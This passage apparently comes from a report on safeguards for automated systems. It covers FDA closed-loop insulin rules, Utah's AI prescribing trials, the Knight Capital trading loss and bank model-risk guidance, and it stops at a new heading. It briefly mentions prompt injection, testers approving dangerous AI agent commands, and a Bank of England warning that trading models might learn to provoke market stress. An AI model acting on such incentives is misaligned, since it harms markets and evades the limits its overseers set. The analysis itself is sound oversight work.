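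Glucose sensors have their own special controls, as do pumps that take commands from a controller. The FDA codified the sensor controls in its *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022).

### Guidance and standards for closed-loop devices

Insulin systems belong to a wider group of devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, including some ventilators and anaesthesia machines. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers the group. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that does not follow it has to satisfy the agency some other way.

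The guidance recommends limits on the size of a dose, on how fast it changes and on the total over time, including any drug the body has not yet responded to. It also recommends that devices have fallback modes for faults and that manufacturers check that users can take over in time. It warns that a controller can hide a patient's decline by giving more and more of a drug to keep blood pressure steady, so that the blood pressure alarm never sounds. The FDA therefore recommends that the device show how much it has delivered and warn users when delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected.

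For the engineering process, the FDA refers manufacturers to the 2020 edition of IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for closed-loop controllers. A manufacturer that follows it specifies how quickly the system should reach its target and how far it may overshoot, analyses disturbances (most obviously meals, in an insulin system), defines a fallback mode and logs what the controller does.

The FDA also recommends ISO 14971, the general risk management standard for medical devices, which lists risk controls in order of preference. A manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe. If some risk remains, it should add protective measures to the device or the manufacturing process, and it should rely on warnings and training only after that. A pump too small to hold a dangerous dose would be inherently safe. The 6-unit cap and the automatic suspension are protective measures,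 and the hydroxyurea warning is safety information, the least preferred kind of control.

This order does not rank hardware above software. A protective measure can be a valve or a line of code, provided the manufacturer shows that it works. The standard clearly ranks warnings last, and the testers who approved dangerous commands for Claude Code illustrate why.

### Changing the algorithm after approval

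Manufacturers of AI devices often want to retrain a model after it reaches the market, but a significant change to a device normally needs a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), first issued in final form in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, describes an alternative for AI-enabled software. According to Vecchione's summary of an earlier version, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that once the FDA has approved the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, but changes outside the plan can still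 require a new submission.

A glucose predictor suits such a plan well because anyone can check whether a new version meets the conditions for release. Its manufacturer could propose retraining it once a year on data from more patients, and releasing the new version only if its prediction error falls and simulated patients spend no more time below 70 mg/dL than with the old one.

### Why language models fit this route poorly

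An insulin controller takes one main input, a glucose reading, and outputs an amount of insulin. A sensor shows within a few hours whether the dose was about right, and decades of research on insulin let engineers simulate thousands of patients before they test the controller on a real one. Because a glucose reading cannot contain an instruction, the controller is not open to prompt injection through its readings, although a reading can still be wrong.

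A general-purpose language model has none of these advantages. The FDA requires clinical data for every use a manufacturer claims, and nobody can list all the uses of a model that answers any question. The special controls also require a controller to keep working safely when it receives data outside its specified bounds, but such bounds are hard to define for free text. For many medical decisions, no sensor shows within hours whether the decision was right. In an AI prescribing service, like those in Utah's trials, a missed diagnosis might go unnoticed for months.

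Change control would be difficult too. A new version of a language model can behave differently on thousands of tasks, including ones its developer didn't mean to affect. A company that builds a medical product on another company's model may not know what has changed. It could keep using one fixed version, but only while the supplier offers it.

The breadth of the task is a bigger obstacle than the use of machine learning. In its 2023 guidance, the FDA makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, but it expects some controllers to use it and asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training data and to discuss their test plans with the agency. A language model that calculated insulin doses and commanded a pump would meet the FDA's definition of a glycaemic controller. Its manufacturer would need the same clinical data, cleared sensors and fallback modes as Tandem, and would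 have to explain why a simpler algorithm would not be enough.

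## Utah's trials of AI prescribing, 2026

Utah was the first US state to let an AI system take part in prescribing drugs. Doctronic, a New York company, began renewing existing prescriptions there around the start of 2026, and in October Nolla Health gained permission to issue new ones for acne. The AI makes decisions that would otherwise need a clinician's licence. Physicians approve every prescription at first, and the state lets them check fewer as evidence builds up. A wrong renewal usually causes harm more slowly than a wrong insulin dose, so the harm is harder to notice.

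### Utah's regulatory sandbox

Both trials run in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which a state relaxes certain rules for one company for a limited time. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field, here the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign any agreement to relax a rule. The first term lasts at most 12 months, and the state can end it at any time for any reason. Doctronic's first term ran from October 2025 to October 2026, and the office decides on any extension.

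### One renewal, from interview to pharmacy

The terms of the first trial are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a signed contract despite its title. Suppose a patient has run out of refills for lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. The renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
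2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, dose and name, and turns the patient away if the name does not match.
3. The system looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
4. A chatbot interviews the patient about why they take the drug, whether it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
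5. The system applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.
6. In the first phase, a Utah physician approves the renewal. It then goes to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose, and the patient has to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

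The agreement came with a list of 192 drugs, none of them controlled substances (drugs under special legal restrictions because of the risk of abuse). According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that painkillers were excluded, but the list includes the painkillers ibuprofen and naproxen. The state later removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets.

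### Which limits are outside the model

The drug list is the firmest of these limits. If ordinary code checks each renewal against the list before it reaches a pharmacy, no conversation with the chatbot can produce an opioid prescription. The agreement requires Doctronic to keep to the list but does not specify how the software should enforce it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports "hard stops" against controlled substances. The identity check and the Surescripts lookup are also partly independent of the model, because other organisations supply the data.

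The pharmacist is a further outside check and can gather information the chatbot can't. A commentator quoted in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril.

During the interview, the model has to judge whether "a bit dizzy lately" is a side effect and whether it matters enough to involve a physician. Escalation is therefore mostly a model guardrail, because the model can't escalate a problem it misses. A few triggers, such as a dose that differs from the pharmacy record, can be fixed rules. Doctronic also has a second language model review every conversation, but it may miss the same problems as the first. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities under deliberate misuse, although the office thought the trial's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely.

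Shorter renewals limit how long a mistake can last, but refusing a renewal can also be unsafe. A patient who runs out of a heart drug can be harmed, as can a patient whose insulin pump stops.

### Staged withdrawal of physician review

The agreement sets out three phases of physician review. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it has gone there. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

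Accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. The Becker's Hospital Review article *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement counts 250 patients in total, but the state has since changed this so that each group of medications moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

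Requiring 250 reviews for each drug group, instead of 250 in total, was an important improvement. The list has 192 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug, and the system could have finished the first phase having renewed hardly any prescriptions for blood thinners. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will review 2,250 prescriptions before the last group moves to the next phase.

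Even so, 250 reviews can rule out only fairly high error rates. By the rule of three, if physicians find no harmful error in 250 renewals, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is

3/250 = 0.012, or 1.2%

This is about 1 renewal in 83. At 10,000 renewals a month, a rate that high would mean 120 harmful ones. If the next 1,000 reviews were also clean, the bound would fall to 3/1,250, or 24 a month. Both figures assume that physicians catch every harmful error, which is optimistic because a physician who reads the chatbot's notes may not notice a question it failed to ask.

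The agreement lists performance measures for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that under a later agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and 99% of the next 1,000.

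### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small, without giving a number. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The published percentages work out as follows:

| Outcome | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72 |
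| – first physician agreed | 65.5 |
| – first physician wanted more information | 6.5 |
| AI escalated to a physician | 28 |
| – physician thought this appropriate | 19.3 |
| – physician thought this too cautious | 8.7 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that the drug was still suitable. A second physician then reviewed these cases and usually thought the extra information unnecessary.

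Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had objected to, so the second review could only raise the rate. A second physician might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first accepted, so 91% is the fairer figure. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, uses the 97% figure and calls the results "very reasonable". Either figure would fall short of Legion's pass mark if the two trials measure agreement in the same way.

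The small sample also leaves a wide margin of error. If it contained 250 requests, for example, 180 would have been recommended renewals, and the 95% confidence interval around 91% would run from about 86% to 94%.

A disagreement is not necessarily a dangerous error. About three months into the trial, the office said that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as anything from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. This is mildly reassuring, but the evidence covers few patients, and a serious incident would be reported only if someone connected the injury to a renewal. With the Therac-25, people often failed to connect injuries to the machine or report them.

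The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides that the office prepared for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison is sensible because physicians differ on many borderline cases, but it can't reveal errors that arise when the AI and the reviewers all rely on the same incomplete interview. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which should be more informative if the evaluators can check patient outcomes as well as physician agreement.

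The main evidence in Doctronic's pre-trial proposal was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of them, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Urgent-care patients come with a new complaint, so treating them is a different task from renewing a prescription, which depends on whether anything has changed since a physician chose the drug.

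Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations were too cautious. That would help some patients, but the tuned system would no longer be the one that physicians had reviewed. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted product with less scrutiny than it first received. The FDA approves plans for changes to medical AI partly to prevent this.

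### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Nolla's trial goes further than Doctronic's because no physician has chosen the drug beforehand. The company announced the one-year trial on 5 October 2026. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), an adult in Utah verifies their identity, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, with a prescription if appropriate. The service starts at $4.99 a month.

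The AI can prescribe only first-line creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe anything taken by mouth, including isotretinoin, a much stronger acne drug. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that, according to Nolla, the system selects from preapproved treatments and cannot devise its own. The short list limits the harm from a mistake, since even a badly mistaken model can only choose an unsuitable cream or gel.

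Other rules block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. These rules depend on accurate information. A fixed rule can reject every patient whose severity score is above 3.5, but if a model assigns the score from photographs and scores a severe case too low, the rule won't reject that patient. An insulin controller has the same weakness when its sensor is wrong.

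The three companies' stages compare as follows:

| | Doctronic (renewals) | Legion (psychiatric renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
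| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Samples, and audits after incidents | 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then 99% | 95% |

The Nolla column is based on ABC News, which quotes the company, and the state's account is similar. ASCO AI in Oncology instead describes one physician approving every prescription for the first 100 patients, daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To advance, Nolla also needs written approval from the state and must have had no serious adverse events. If a severe one occurs later, the company must report it within 24 hours and have physicians review every prescription again.

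If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. With 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. Those rates would be alarming for a blood thinner, but decades of use give good reason to expect a much lower rate for acne creams, so the state can reasonably accept a smaller test. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

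### The medical objections and the case for access

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's trial immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

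The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) points out that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. The state also offered the board a role in reviewing data and future proposals, and the two sides have since set up a working group. The reply gave good reason not to stop the first phase, but it had much less bearing on whether physicians should later stop approving renewals in advance, the change the trial is meant to make possible.

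The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians, students and specialists, addressed the later phases in June. It argued that agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself show that the AI is safe to work alone. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems, contributes to medication errors or works worse for some groups of patients. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily.

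Automation bias could affect the trial's results, because physicians reviewing a recommendation already know what the AI concluded. Utah could measure this by adding cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. Utah could also have some physicians decide without seeing the AI's answer.

Utah justifies the trial mainly as a way to improve access. Its memorandum cites estimates that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year, and that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI takes minutes. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of failures to take medicines to difficulty in getting a prescription, including its cost. By his estimate, faster renewals could not prevent most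 of those deaths. The office acknowledged in its update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

The memorandum also compares the AI with ordinary care, which is often less thorough than the objections imply. Physicians covering for colleagues approve queues of renewals with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. But the office concedes that this comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist often knows the patient or at least talks to them face to face. It also concedes that a full medical record is most useful in long-term illness, the trial's main subject.

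Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not test results or a physician's notes. If a hospital diagnoses the patient on lisinopril with kidney disease, and the patient doesn't mention it, the pharmacy record may be unchanged. The office considered requiring access to full records but decided against it because the requirement would exclude many of the people the trial is meant to help. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment.

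One of its reasons was that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. This is only partly convincing, because the same memorandum gives metformin and statins, which are both on the list, as examples of drugs for which laboratory results are useful.

The office proposed stricter conditions for some riskier drugs. A patient on the blood thinner apixaban would answer set questions about bleeding before each refill, get only 30 days' supply at first and see a physician after about 90 days. Current laboratory results would also have to be on file before release. This last condition is particularly useful because ordinary code can check for a recent result without relying on the chatbot's judgement.

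### Who is liable

Under the agreement, an injured patient can still seek any legal remedy against Doctronic, and the company has to cover claims against the state offices that signed. The state now requires companies in the prescribing trials to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves.

The relief concerns professional licensing. Utah agreed not to take action against Doctronic for practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. It made a similar promise to any physician who acts only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. The office says in its FAQ that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that promise. A patient could still sue the physician, but the physician would not face discipline under the listed rules for this role alone.

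Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and its FAQ now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Mello finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability when an error injures a patient, and the American College of Physicians also considers the question unresolved. A court would still have to decide how to divide responsibility among the company, the named physician and perhaps the pharmacist.

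### State permission and the FDA

In the United States, states license people to practise medicine, and the FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can waive state requirements but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA permission before the trial started. She also asks whether an AI tool can prescribe at all, or only licensed humans can.

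Utah replies that its agreements apply only to state law and do not interfere with the FDA's authority. This is correct, but it does not answer Gerke's questions. Doctronic's agreement makes the company responsible for getting any federal permits it needs. In principle, a product could have Utah's permission to prescribe and still be an unauthorised device under federal law.

The office has shown the medical board several long-term arrangements, one of which would combine the two systems. The FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would supervise it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then oversee it as it oversees physicians. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also argued for licensing AI, with common standards for when it is ready to practise. Each company in Utah now has its own agreement, and the office had about 40 new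 proposals to assess when it presented these ideas to the board.

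## The Knight Capital trading loss and the rule on pre-trade limits

A US rule on automated trading requires every stockbroker with direct access to US exchanges to have systems that check each order before it reaches the market. Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, had left gaps in its checks, and a software error on 1 August 2012 cost it more than $460 million. The software contained no AI. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

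### Old code on the eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, split a customer's order (the parent) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought 100 at a time, the counter tracked the shares bought so that buying stopped at 1,000. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, and Power Peg could no longer detect when a parent order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

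In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start handling small investors' orders on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing the flag would have been harmless if Knight had removed the old Power Peg code from every server.

1. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
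2. At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
3. Orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping.
4. Senior staff saw a large position building up in a holding account for unmatched trades. The account took in positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from.
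5. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. New orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. From 212 parent orders, SMARS had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion in short positions. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

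### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. As the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) explains, it also covers brokers that let customers trade on an exchange under the broker's name. A broker must have automatic controls reasonably designed to block an order if:

- it would take the customer or the broker past a credit or capital threshold fixed in advance
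- its price or size is outside set limits, either alone or together with other orders over a short period
- it appears to duplicate another order
- it would break a trading rule that applies before an order goes out.

If a broker sets a threshold of $50 million and already has $49.9 million in positions and unfilled orders, its software should reject a new order for $200,000, even if that order looks reasonable by itself. As with payments, the broker needs a limit on the total as well as on each order.

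*Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires the broker to keep direct control of these safeguards, with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks. A hedge fund's AI agent therefore could not raise its own credit limit at the broker. The rule gives less protection against the broker's own software, because the same firm runs both the software and the limit.

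The rule sets no dollar figures. The broker chooses its own thresholds, reviews the controls at least once a year and has its chief executive certify that they comply with the rule. The FDA similarly lets the manufacturer of an insulin controller set the maximum dose.

### The limits Knight had

Knight had several controls, and none of them stopped the orders.

| Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
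| Checks on orders before they reached SMARS | The error arose inside SMARS |
| Price limit of 9.5% from the best quoted price | Did not apply to the 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| $2 million limit on the holding account | Had no connection to the software that sent orders |
| Position limits for some trading groups | Ignored orders that had not yet gone through |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | Sent no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged in heavy trading |

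The most obvious gap was the lack of a check on orders leaving SMARS, Knight's order router. A program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have found a mismatch as soon as Power Peg bought more shares than a customer had asked for. Power Peg's own counter had once done this job. Like the Therac-25's checks, though, the counter was part of the program it was supposed to stop, and Knight disabled it by accident while changing something else.

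One of Knight's trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down certain strategies when they lost too much. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send bad orders. In its compliance review for the new rule, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

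The SEC concluded that a second technician's check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### The largest loss under a cap

A simple formula gives the most that a runaway system can lose before somebody or something stops it:

largest loss = size per action × actions per minute × minutes to stop

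For payments, the size is the amount of each payment. Trades are different because the firm gets shares in return and loses only part of their value, so the size is the loss per trade. Knight lost $460 million on 4 million trades, or $115 each, and made about 89,000 trades a minute:

$115 × 89,000 × 45 ≈ $460 million

A cap on order size would have done little, since the average trade was only about 100 shares. Stopping sooner would have greatly reduced the loss, which at the same average rate would have been about $100 million after ten minutes and $10 million after one.

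A cumulative stop limits the total loss without anyone having to notice the problem first. At $10 million a minute, a stop at $20 million would have tripped in about two minutes. This is a rough estimate, because $460 million was the final loss on the positions, and a live measure might have shown much smaller losses in the first few minutes.

A limit on positions is more dependable because a computer can add up shares bought and sold without knowing their eventual price. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. If Knight had connected the $2 million limit on its holding account to SMARS, trading would have stopped in about a second. At the 7% that Knight lost overall, the loss on $2 million of positions would have been about $140,000.

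Because the account held other kinds of positions, such a tight limit might also have stopped trading on ordinary busy days and left customers' orders unfilled. But even a limit of $200 million would have tripped in less than a minute and a half, with a loss of roughly $14 million.

The count also has to be current. If it is ten seconds behind, a program trading at Knight's rate adds another $25 million in positions after it passes the limit. The check should therefore run before each order is sent, and it should include orders already sent but not yet filled.

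The formula also applies to slower systems. An agent making 50,000 payments a day sends about 35 a minute. If each payment is capped at $5,000 and it takes 20 minutes for someone to stop the agent, the largest possible loss is about $3.5 million. Knight could sell most of what it had bought, but a payment to a fraudster may be lost entirely.

### Limits outside the firm

Exchanges have their own limits, which a broker cannot change. Market-wide circuit breakers pause all US share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Since 2013, price bands have blocked trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses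 for five minutes.

Circuit breakers would not have helped Knight. It was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts, so it did not push the whole market down. Price bands might have limited the damage in the worst-hit stocks, but Knight could still lose money on stocks whose prices stayed within their bands.

Since 2018, the EU trading rules known as MiFID II have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, which cancels all their unfilled orders at once but does not undo completed trades. The rules also require a throttle that disables a trading system after it has repeated a strategy a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. For a fault like Knight's, the throttle is the better safeguard because it works even if no one has found the cause.

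Exchanges can reverse some trading errors by cancelling trades made at clearly mistaken prices. For an event affecting so many stocks, the price had to be at least 30% away from the reference price, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks. A lower threshold would have helped Knight at the expense of investors who had traded with it in good faith and might already have resold the shares.

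The last layer is capital, the money a firm must hold to absorb losses. Knight did not have enough and needed $400 million from outside investors within days. In July 2013 it merged with a rival, GETCO.

Apart from capital, these safeguards are almost all independent software limits. This is a serious objection to the view that only hardware can limit consequential actions. As with payments, software can check prices and totals that no physical device can detect. An exchange's limits also run on the exchange's own machines, so a faulty program at a broker cannot change them.

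Software limits still have to be strict. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The hard limits prevented most of the damage. A pop-up had also listed 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without reading them all, a weakness it shared with Claude Code's approval requests.

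Physical disconnection has a place as a last resort. The SEC found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, which nobody had given them. Disconnecting in the first minute would have prevented nearly all the loss. Disconnection is only partly safe, however, because the firm still holds whatever it has already bought while prices keep moving.

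### How banks validate their models

Pre-trade limits block bad orders regardless of their cause. Banks also use models to make lending decisions, value securities and flag suspected fraud, and supervisors expect them to check how well those models work. The main US guidance from 2011 was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it in April 2026. The Fed issued it jointly with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

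Validation under SR 26-2 has three parts. Reviewers first check whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense. They then compare its outputs with what happened. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 loans will default and 300 do, instead of the expected 200, the bank should probably recalibrate it. Finally, the bank keeps monitoring the model as its customers and the economy change. The reviewers should be expert and independent, with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

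A bank normally validates a model before first using it. A bank with an urgent need can start earlier if it adds controls, such as limits on the model's use. The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the Federal Reserve calls "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank has to choose suitable controls for these systems under its general risk management. The guidance also excludes rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it, so it would probably have excluded a router like SMARS too.

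The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that regulators were right to stop applying an ill-fitting framework to language models, but that putting nothing in its place is dangerous. Parts of the old method still work. A bank can compare outputs with outcomes, for example by checking whether an agent paid the right supplier the right amount. Examining the design is much harder when the bank rents a language model from a company that discloses little about its training.

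The UK's equivalent is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold. Its five principles cover the identification and classification of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. A named senior manager must be responsible for the whole framework. Unlike the US guidance, it also asks banks to consider similar checks for important rule-based calculations.

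The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers the reliability of financial firms' computer systems. Firms must test, approve and verify system changes, a requirement aimed at mistakes like the missed eighth server. They must also report major incidents, manage their dependence on technology suppliers and design their networks so that they can cut connections instantly. This last duty is the closest to a hardware-level constraint, although a firm can meet it with software.

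### Supervisors on AI agents

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Each trade such a model made could be within the firm's limits. Pre-trade checks would cap the firm's exposure but would not reveal that the model was trying to make stress more likely.

Financial firms have mostly kept agents away from tasks such as executing trades or starting payments. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results of a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents and 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents for such tasks within a year. Although 94%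 had firm-wide AI policies, only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

US regulators have begun to fill the gap that SR 26-2 left. In April, the OCC (2026) announced in a bulletin that the agencies would ask for comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In November, it published a framework for its examiners, which uses the US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence". The framework (OCC, 2026) bases the strength of a bank's controls on the consequences of failure, not the sophistication of the model, so a simple agent that can start transactions may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. These are the right priorities, and Power Peg is a good example of a simple program with far too much access.

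According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may look at which actions an agent can take, whether the bank can reverse them and whether it has tested how to suspend the agent. They may also treat an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit. The framework creates no new requirements for banks. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers their examiners may use. State attorneys general have asked Congress to reverse the federal agencies' exclusion of agentic AI, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

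Three US regulators have asked banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

The FCA holds a firm and its senior managers responsible for an AI system even when another company built it. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms must show they understand how much autonomy a system has and which controls it needs in real time and under stress. The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers whose own AI agents make payments.

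*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, consider overall accountability a more important safeguard than human approval. Accountability gives managers a reason to pay for good controls, but it did not ensure them at Knight. Five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate under Rule 15c3-5. He believed he was certifying that the firm's controls complied with the rule, but the certificate mistakenly stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

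## AI agents that move money from customers' accounts

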